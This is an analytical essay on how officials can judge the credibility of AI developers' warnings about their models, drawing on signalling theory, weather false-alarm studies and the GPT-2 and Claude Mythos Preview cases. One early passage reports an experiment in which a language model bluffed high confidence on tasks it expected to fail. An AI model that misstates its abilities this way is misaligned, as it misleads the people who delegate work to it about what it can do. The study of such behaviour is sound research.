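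In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers people who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they don't know. They can judge that person's reliability only by conduct, so the person benefits from supplying accurate and valuable information, and may at some point also benefit from exploiting the reputation this builds. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in such models as a period of trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

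Trust need not collapse all at once, though. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to senders whose information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Because honest gurus are sometimes wrong too, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". This version fits AI developers better, because an official can rarely prove that a false alarm was deliberate.

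An official who expects such behaviour should give less credit for restraint. If promotional developers kept quiet about their early models just as often as candid ones, a quiet safe release would leave her estimate at 50 percent. Restraint builds credibility only to the extent that something deters promotional developers from imitating it, such as needing publicity now to raise money.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the role of the agent in their delegation game and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of those tasks, but it bluffed less than their theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is secure. Companies may well behave differently, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that real senders protect a reputation as precisely as the theoretical models assume.

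### Honest advisers who hold back

Reputation can also distort what honest senders report. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She cares only about good policy, but she may still recommend affirmative action so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

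In Morris's model a good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction. Suppose that this direction is towards warning, that advisers' information is right 75 percent of the time, and that the decision maker thinks good and bad advisers equally likely. If good advisers tell the truth and bad ones always warn, Morris's formulas give these results:

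- an adviser who warns and turns out to be wrong is 20 percent likely to be good;
- an adviser who warns and turns out to be right is 43 percent likely to be good, which is still below the starting 50 percent;
- an adviser who does not warn is certain to be good, even if the danger was real.

In the earlier example, a true warning slightly improved the developer's reputation because promotional developers failed to warn about 20 percent of real dangers, while candid ones missed only 10 percent. In Morris's model, the bad adviser warns whenever she sees danger and sometimes when she doesn't, so a correct warning never improves an adviser's reputation. If the promotional developers in the example warned about 95 percent of their dangerous models, a confirmed warning would lower the chance that a developer is candid from 50 to 49 percent.

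An honest adviser who believes there is a danger therefore has to choose between improving today's decision and having more influence over later ones. Morris proves that an honest adviser who cares enough about later decisions conveys no information today. Her concern for her reputation is self-defeating, because once honest advisers seldom warn, a warning makes its sender look even worse, and the decision maker learns less and less from either kind of adviser.

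Morris finds that a complete breakdown is certain only when today's decision matters little compared with later ones, so an AI developer in his model would still report a catastrophe. But it might keep quiet about smaller problems, which could be the first signs of a larger one. People do seem reluctant to give warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. This differs from the fear in Morris's model, where an adviser suffers even when she is right.

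According to Morris, decision makers still have reason to consider an adviser's reputation. Concern for reputation restrains bad advisers, who sometimes give honest advice to improve their standing, and reputation helps the decision maker identify them. Either benefit can outweigh the harm done when honest advisers stay silent.

His result also fails if an adviser can prove afterwards what she knew at the time. A developer that kept dated test results and let a government laboratory inspect them would have less reason to suppress a worrying finding, because officials could see that it had grounds for the warning even if the model later proved safe.

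### How sure to be before warning

Even an honest developer has to decide how strong its evidence should be before it gives a warning. If it waits until it is nearly certain, it will be right more often, but officials will have less time to respond.

Paté-Cornell's *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986) treats warning as an engineering problem. Her model combines the quality of the signal with how people respond, given their memory of earlier alerts, and weighs false alerts against lead time. Her later *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* uses a smoke alarm as an illustration. People switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, while one that is not sensitive enough sounds only after the fire is out of control. She argues that setting the threshold requires a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Missed dangers also reduce trust in a warning system, so a developer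 cannot protect its credibility simply by warning less.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) estimate that answering the shepherd boy's cry costs the villagers $60 in lost work and that a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his warnings could then be false. On this reading, the boy may have been behaving sensibly, and the villagers were wrong to lose patience after two or three false alarms.

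If officials are going to lose patience with false alarms anyway, a developer has to allow for that when deciding when to warn. Roulston and Smith's simplest model can be applied to the official with a 20 percent threshold. Suppose that a developer's estimates of danger are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and that officials respond more often to a developer that warns only when the danger is higher. If it warns whenever the danger is above 20 percent, they act on 20 percent of its warnings, and if it warns only above 60 percent, they act on 60 percent.

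| How officials respond | The developer warns above | Average loss per release |
|---|---|---|
| They act on every warning | 20% | 1.8 |
| They act more often when the bar is higher | 20% | 4.4 |
| They act more often when the bar is higher | 60% | 3.6 |

When officials are impatient, the developer's best warning threshold is 60 percent. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used about the same threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look much too high if everyone responded to every warning.

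Carrying this figure over to AI would be a mistake. The model spreads the estimates evenly, so highly probable dangers are far more common in it than in the 5 percent example. When Roulston and Smith make confident forecasts rare and the audience very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the average loss by less than 5 percent. A developer with a 60 percent threshold would also stay silent about an AI model it considers 50 percent likely to be dangerous, which many people would consider indefensible.

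They prefer that forecasters state a probability and let each user decide what to do with it. A developer that reports "about 30 percent" does not have to guess the official's costs or how many false alarms she will tolerate. An agency that passes warnings on faces the same choice, because it has to balance the response it wants today against its reputation for later warnings. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* describes this trade-off for bodies such as the World Health Organization.

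The threshold also affects how an official should read the developer's record. The candid developer in the worked example gave false alarms about only 2 percent of safe models. A developer that warns whenever the chance of danger is above 20 percent may deliberately accept a much higher rate. An official who takes those false alarms as self-promotion will stop listening to a developer that is using the official's own threshold.

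### Warnings that prevent the harm

So far we have assumed that the official always finds out whether the model was dangerous, but often she won't. If a developer warns her, she restricts the model, and nothing happens, she may not be able to tell whether the warning was false or the restriction worked.

If she counts this as a false alarm, she lowers the chance that the developer is candid to 2.4 percent. If the model was dangerous, she should have raised it to 53 percent. Recording the outcome as unknown would hardly help the developer. Candid developers sent only 320 of the 4,320 warnings in the example, so without knowing the outcome she should put the chance at 7.4 percent. The developer's next warning would then raise her estimate of danger only to 5.4 percent, and she would ignore it. A developer can lose nearly all its credibility in this way even if its first warning was true and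 worked.

In Arghal and colleagues' game, a user learns whether an AI agent can do a task only if she delegates it, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by discouraging her from delegating. With warnings the problem is reversed, because an official learns whether a warning was true mainly when she does not act on it. A promotional developer is therefore least likely to be exposed if the official acts on every warning.

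She can still count how often a developer warns, but the developer can easily manipulate that count. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies cases where receivers see a sender's past messages but not whether they were true, and points out that the frequency of the messages does not reveal the sender's strategy. In the worked example, candid developers warn about 6.4 percent of their models. A promotional developer could warn about a random 6.4 percent of its models and leave the same record.

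Officials have a better remedy with AI than forecasters have with storms, because a laboratory can go on testing a model after they have restricted it. With the test described earlier, a positive result would raise the chance that the developer is candid from 7.4 to 36 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 3 percent. It therefore makes sense to finish testing a model even after the developer has withdrawn it and the urgency has gone, because otherwise the developer may never get credit for having been right.

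There is little public pressure to do this. Paté-Cornell writes that when risk management works, "no one hears about it". She describes an airline that changed its maintenance procedures after her team calculated the chance of an accident that had never happened. If the change prevents such an accident, nobody will know.

### Statements that no outcome refutes

Sometimes a developer announces only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did about a coming model in 2026. This statement describes the developer's uncertainty, so it was still true even if the model proves harmless. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house never burned down.

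The comparison is fair, but it also protects a developer that uses the phrase about every model it makes. An official can still learn from how often developers use the phrase. Suppose candid developers say they cannot rule out danger for 98 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones, while promotional developers say it for 80 percent of both. Even if she knows the developer is candid, the statement should raise her estimate of danger only from 5 to about 15 percent. If she doesn't know which kind of developer it is and the model proves safe, her estimate that the developer is candid should fall from 50 to 27 percent, a much smaller drop than after a false alarm in plain words.

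She could learn more if the developer gave a number. If a developer puts the danger at 20 percent when it is really 5 percent, one safe release is still only weak evidence of the error, because a safe outcome has an 80 percent chance at the stated figure and a 95 percent chance at the true one. Ten such releases, all safe, are between five and six times as likely at 5 percent as at 20 percent.

Statisticians have developed scoring rules that reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. But Arghal and colleagues note in their review of this research that some of the rules' guarantees fail when the outcome depends on a decision informed by the forecast, or when the forecaster has a stake in that decision. Both conditions usually hold for a developer's warning, since officials may restrict the model and the developer cares whether they do.

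People can easily read too much into a run of good outcomes, as happened with NASA's space shuttle. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that faults in the heat-shield tiles would destroy the shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. She writes that NASA apparently found this too high, because the shuttle had since flown a number of times without losing a tile, and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted only one tile lost in 68 flights and estimated one accident in 3,000 flights. After the shuttle lost two more tiles, the same method put the risk back at about one in 1,000.

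Sixty-eight flights without an accident caused by the tiles could not show whether the risk was one in 1,000 or one in 3,000, because the chance of such a record is 93 percent at the first level of risk and 98 percent at the second. Technicians had found some very poorly bonded tiles during maintenance, and Paté-Cornell had relied on this evidence, which NASA could check without waiting for an accident. An official can similarly check a developer's statement that "we cannot rule out" a danger by asking which test results left the developer unsure and what result would have let it rule the danger out. If the developer cannot name such a result, the official has little reason to treat the statement as a warning.

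## Experiments and field studies of warnings outside AI

The theory so far predicts that false alarms lower belief and that a sender's sacrifices raise it. Researchers have tested both predictions on people, mostly with weather warnings and crises between states. Weather researchers usually count false alarms as a share of warnings. If a forecaster warns ten times and the storm comes three times, the false-alarm ratio is 70 percent. The candid developer in the worked example has a ratio of 30 percent, and the promotional one has a ratio of 95 percent.

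### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early experimental work, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). His subjects expected an electric shock after a series of three warnings, and had three minutes in which they could protect themselves. He wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on people's fear from the effect on their protective behaviour. That was difficult because most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so in his next experiment he put subjects under time pressure. Similarly, if an official can easily restrict a model at the first hint of trouble, her quick action shows little about how worried she is.

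LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms with money at stake. LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The 354 participants who remained after exclusions were mostly students at the University of Washington. Each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent. Each night, a computerised aid advised salting if the chance of frost reached a set threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent depending on the group. A control group saw the forecast temperature without advice.

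| Aid advised salting from | Warnings in 60 nights | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants agreed with the aid no more often than people who never saw its advice.

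Trust rose as false alarms fell, but the total difference was less than half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate in the paper's press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (InsuranceNewsNet), and say false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

Participants trusted the aid with the 40 percent threshold most, but it had no influence on what they did. They had good reason to overrule it, because it advised against salting the roads on nights with a 30 percent chance of frost. The aid with the 10 percent threshold also had little influence. It advised salting on 56 nights out of 60, so its advice carried almost no information, and participants may have given it little weight out of sound judgment rather than irritation with false alarms. Warnings from a developer that warns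 about nearly every model would be similarly uninformative.

The experiment also can't show how people treat a source whose warnings are usually right, because even the most cautious aid was wrong in more than half of its warnings.

### Whether stating a probability helps

Half of the participants who received advice also saw the numerical probability of frost, which helped more than any change in the threshold. With the 20 percent aid, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991. Perfect obedience would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half of the gap. It also seemed to raise trust, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference was not significant at the usual level. Raising the aid's threshold from 20 to 30 percent without showing the probability made no significant difference to trust, compliance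 or cost. Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters facing an impatient public might raise their threshold, and this result counts against that advice, at least for a small change.

In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc gave some participants an explanation instead of a number. He told them how the aid arrived at its advice and that following it would be worthwhile in the long run, but they performed no better. On average, participants followed the aid for only three nights before they abandoned it. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports similar results from an experiment with a similar trade-off between the cost of precaution and a possible loss. People took precautions more often when forecasts gave probabilities than when they gave only a recommendation, because the false certainty of a recommendation made it vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that combined the two had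 most of the benefits of each, and there was little evidence that an explanation could replace the probabilities.

People who are given a probability can still fail to act when the danger is unlikely but serious. In another of LeClerc's experiments, with 178 students, salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of frost was above about 17 percent. People who saw both the advice and the probability did better overall than people who saw neither, but they still chose not to salt at least half the time when they should have. LeClerc suggests that a probability just above 17 percent may have seemed too low to spend money on. An official who hears "about 10 percent" may react in the same way, even if her own threshold for acting is 5 percent, so a developer that gives her a probability should probably also recommend an action.

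Participants who first saw a long run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Those who saw probabilities lost less trust when forecasts went wrong, perhaps because a forecast of a 30 percent chance of a cold night doesn't seem mistaken when the night stays warm.

### Tornado warnings and what people did

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms do harm anywhere, it should be visible here. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different recent false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They found that longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms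 increased them, so the National Weather Service could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to catch more tornadoes.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons attributes the result to residents who hear repeated false alarms and become less inclined to heed the warning that could save them. But he and Sutter had no record of what the victims heard, believed or did. They would have found the same result if areas with high false-alarm ratios differed in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier and that their statistical controls missed.

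For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 areas between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. They estimated that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. The effect is substantial, but lacking a family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in the odds of acting as a rise of nearly 40 points in the ratio.

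Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11 percent of the sampled households took part. The 804 people lived in just 17 places, so other differences between those places could have produced the pattern.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the reverse. They surveyed about 4,000 people online in twelve southeastern states and asked whether they had acted after an earlier tornado alert. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict their answers. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by just under 1 percent for each percentage point in the false-alarm ratio they perceived. So were people who thought alerts were more accurate. Both results can hold because the two opinions were almost unrelated.

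After a false alarm, 58 percent of respondents expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44 percent expected to be more critical of it. When a tornado failed to appear, they mostly reported relief and gratitude, and their anger did not change significantly. Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are unsure whether to warn should do so.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

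The conflict between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard errors that Lim and colleagues report imply 95 percent confidence intervals in which a county ratio 10 points higher reduces the odds of action by at most about 3 percent in one pair of their surveys and about 6 percent in the other. Trainor and colleagues' figure of 18 percent is well outside both intervals.

However, Trainor and colleagues surveyed people about a warning a few weeks old, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. The southeastern counties also had very high false alarm ratios, averaging 87 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. If trust falls mainly when a source goes from usually right to usually wrong, a study of places where nearly all warnings are false may miss the drop.

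Part of the dispute comes from confusing actual false alarm ratios with perceived ones. Respondents in both surveys had little idea how often their local warnings were false. In the national survey, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio exceeded 50 percent in most of the areas. In the Southeast survey, the average guess was 39 percent. A county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' estimates in either survey's statistical model.

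So if the actual ratio does change behaviour, the main reason can't be that residents keep count. The ratio might work through habit, or through local broadcasters and neighbours who have stopped treating warnings as urgent. About 11 percent of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they didn't act partly because nobody else was acting. Trainor and colleagues admit that part of the causal explanation is missing.

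The odd finding about perceived ratios may have a simpler explanation. Someone who goes down to the basement for a tornado that never comes is probably more likely to remember the false alarm than someone who ignored the siren. People who act often would then report more false alarms, even if false alarms make everyone slightly less likely to act. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the effect of false alarms on action from the effect of acting on memory.

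Few people in a warned area die, and surveys cannot include those who do, so a change in the behaviour of a small, exposed group could raise the death toll without showing up in a survey. People in mobile homes are one such group, and Lim and colleagues note that the national survey did not include them.

Residents also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service defines it as a warning with no confirmed tornado in the warned area at the time. Trainor and colleagues' respondents gave several definitions. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause. Some of this second group spoke of being lied to, even though a weather service gains nothing commercially from predicting a tornado.

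### Believing a warning and waiting anyway

People often don't act on warnings, even accurate ones. According to LeClerc, about 40 percent of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death". Some may have doubted the forecast, but people who refuse to evacuate also mention travel costs, dangerous roads and looting. These concerns can keep people at home even if they fully believe the warning.

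The evacuation alarm in the town of Carnation has repeatedly gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says that if it sounded again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but then wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor says nobody joins him at the evacuation site anymore. Similarly, 55 percent of Lim and colleagues' respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning.

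Checking a warning before acting on it is dangerous if floodwater may arrive within the hour, but reasonable when the check is quick and the harm is slow. Laboratory studies of alarms on machinery support this. When half or more of the alarms were false, most participants stopped answering many of them, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid.

### Whether receivers credit a sacrifice

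The weather studies concern senders whom most people assume to be sincere. Political scientists have studied how people treat senders who might be bluffing by running experiments on costly signals, which require the sender to give something up. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Kai Quek compared how people send and receive such signals. Senders behaved more as signaling theory predicts than receivers did, and receivers did not reliably draw the conclusion the sender intended.

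In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found, more encouragingly, that both of Fearon's signals, a public threat and a military mobilisation, made a foreign leader in a hypothetical crisis look more determined. Their participants included current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and members of the Israeli public reacted similarly. But the politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did.

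Quek's participants played a game for money while the Israelis read about a crisis, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. The Israeli study deserves more weight on how officials think, because experiments rarely recruit them. If its result carries over to AI, an official's opinion of the AI industry may affect how she interprets a developer's sacrifice more than her years in government do. A developer that delays a model might then convince officials who already think AI is dangerous and have little effect on the rest. But the politicians were judging a leader's resolve, and they might judge a claim about danger differently.

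### What happens to those who warn

On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Scientists in Botswana had also found it. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron, and by then Britain had banned flights from six countries in southern Africa. The United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans fell on the countries that had announced the variant but missed at least one other country that had it.

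South Africa's warning was true, and it hurt the country because governments believed it and acted on it within days. This differs from Morris's model, in which an honest adviser suffers because listeners doubt her motives.

The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such reports, are meant to protect countries that report outbreaks. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. In return, other governments are supposed to restrict travel no more than the reasonable alternatives would. If their restrictions seriously disrupt travel, they must give the WHO their reasons within 48 hours. But the WHO cannot fine a government that ignores these rules, so a country that reports an outbreak takes a definite risk in exchange for a promise that nobody enforces. The travel bans did not stop South African scientists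 from reporting new variants in 2022. Whether the bans made other governments slower to report is harder to know, because delays in reporting are difficult to detect.

Aviation has dealt with the same problem by limiting the penalty. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington after its crew misread an ambiguous chart and clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident some weeks earlier and told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could revoke their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

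NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot has a clean recent record. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore usually gains by reporting it.

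Some pilots file reports mainly to protect themselves, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often a problem occurs. Because names are removed, a safety analyst can't judge a warning by the sender's record, as the official in the earlier examples did. She has to rely on the details and on whether other crews describe the same hazard. That works in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a report without its sender's name might still be easy to trace, and there would be fewer independent reports to compare it with.

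### What carries over to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how government officials judge warnings from AI developers. The closest is the study of Israeli parliamentarians, who were judging threats of war. The findings in this section therefore apply to AI only by analogy, which is better for some findings than for others.

The people who receive AI warnings are few and mostly expert, and they can keep records on each developer, so they need not be as ignorant of past false alarms as the tornado survey respondents were. But they may have too few known outcomes to judge by. A southeastern county received about twelve or thirteen tornado warnings in five years, and its residents learned the same day whether each had come true. Officials hear far fewer warnings about AI models and may have to record many of the outcomes as unknown.

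The officials' main advantage over a resident of Carnation is that they may be able to test a warning quickly. A government laboratory with access to a model may be able to try a reported jailbreak within hours, while the resident has no quick way to check on a dam. The studies of machine alarms suggest that people who can check keep responding to an unreliable source, so there is reason to expect false alarms about AI to do less damage than false alarms about weather. The advantage disappears if the developer refuses access, or if the danger could spread before the laboratory finishes testing.

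These studies differ from the AI case more in who sends the warning than in who receives it. LeClerc's students had no reason to think that the salting aid was designed to make them waste salt, so they could attribute its false alarms to uncertainty. An official who receives a false alarm from an AI company also has to consider the company's commercial motives, so false alarms probably reduce trust in the company more than they would in a weather service. Some tornado survey respondents accused even the weather service of lying, and a company with a product to sell should expect more distrust.

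The same difference limits the most practical result, that stating a probability helps. LeClerc took his probabilities from real forecasts and made the temperatures in his experiment match them reasonably well. Weather forecasters can offer similarly accurate probabilities because they make thousands of forecasts and check them against what happened. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 10 percent has no comparable record, and it may choose the figure for its effect. Officials can still make some use of the figure if they ask several developers and an outside laboratory to estimate the same danger separately, then ask those who gave the highest and lowest estimates to explain their evidence.

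## Developers' warnings about their own models, 2019 to 2026

Three warnings that developers gave about their own AI models are now old enough to compare with later tests. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject of the user's choice. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and published a much smaller version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right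 decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

OpenAI supported its warning about GPT-2 with benchmark scores and hand-picked sample texts. It said that getting a good sample took a few tries and that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects. This was decent evidence that GPT-2 wrote well, but whether anyone would use it to deceive people was a guess that concerned propaganda and fraud as much as language models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) similarly argues that a proper analysis of malicious use needs people from several fields.

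Outsiders could not check much of it either. The researcher Matt Gardner complained in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator* that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. An official would have had the same reason to be suspicious as when an accuser describes a jailbreak but won't show it to a laboratory.

Many researchers concluded that OpenAI wanted publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, who founded the Keras software library, was among those who called the decision to withhold the full model a fear-mongering publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum's *For Centuries, People Dreamed of a Machine That Can Produce Language* quotes Zachary Lipton, another researcher, who thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how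 unremarkable the technology was. The digital-rights group EFF worried that other laboratories would copy the secrecy, and asked OpenAI to give academics the full model.

People who worked on AI policy were more sympathetic. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, they mostly welcomed an attempt to develop norms for risky research, even if this particular research was not especially risky. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". They approved of the precaution but did not fully believe the warning. Governments played little part, since the institutes that now test models for them did not exist yet.

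OpenAI lost no sales by waiting to release GPT-2, which was a research result and not a product, but it did lose goodwill among researchers. It would have lost about as much goodwill if it had thought the model harmless and wanted the attention, so by Spence's test the loss is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed.

OpenAI did follow through, though, releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. From May it also shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, which partly met EFF's request. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a finding from a partner or malicious use of the newly released version could stop the company from publishing the full model. Meanwhile several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others.

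OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that doesn't show that the company's warning was a false alarm. Until that day, the public had only the smaller versions and other people's copies, so nobody could have seen the public misuse the model OpenAI was withholding.

The same report describes a study in which Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step of the release added little. The report also includes a finding by a centre at the Middlebury Institute that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. The misuse that OpenAI described was therefore possible, but nobody seems to have done much of it. IEEE Spectrum knew of no widely distributed fake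 news article written with the system. OpenAI was probably right about what such models could do and wrong, or at least early, about how many people would use this one for harm.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. Anyone who remembered that announcement as a stunt could see Anthropic's 2026 warning as a second alarm from some of the same people.

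### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a much more specific warning on April 7, 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers' models to reach the same level soon and thought the consequences could be severe.

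Outsiders could inspect some of the evidence. Anthropic described flaws that the affected projects had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document about the flaw. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A developer that can't show its evidence without helping attackers can use this method to prove later what it knew at the time. Outsiders can also count the hashes whose documents Anthropic never publishes. Anthropic also released a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first one Anthropic had published without putting the model on sale.

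In heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Anthropic says it briefed senior officials across the US government on Mythos Preview before any outside release. RTÉ cites a source close to the matter who says the same and adds that important companies were also briefed. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), an Anthropic official says the briefings included NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber-defence agency. Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's side, and it doesn't show how strongly Anthropic described the danger in private.

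Financial authorities responded fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* has the fullest account of the meeting. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with Canadian banks. Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that there was definitely some urgency (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*).

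The Treasury meeting is only weak evidence that officials believed the warning, because it was easy to hold. Most of the chief executives were already in Washington, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). If a meeting costs a thousandth of the loss it could prevent, officials should hold it whenever they see more than a 0.1 percent chance that it will prevent that loss. Bessent and Powell evidently gave the warning some credence, but they could have held the same meeting while thinking the warning was probably exaggerated.

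The behaviour of officials who disliked Anthropic is better evidence. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was still negotiating to use Mythos Preview within days. It also reports that officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. Officials who thought the model ordinary would have had little reason to seek it from a company their own government was trying to blacklist.

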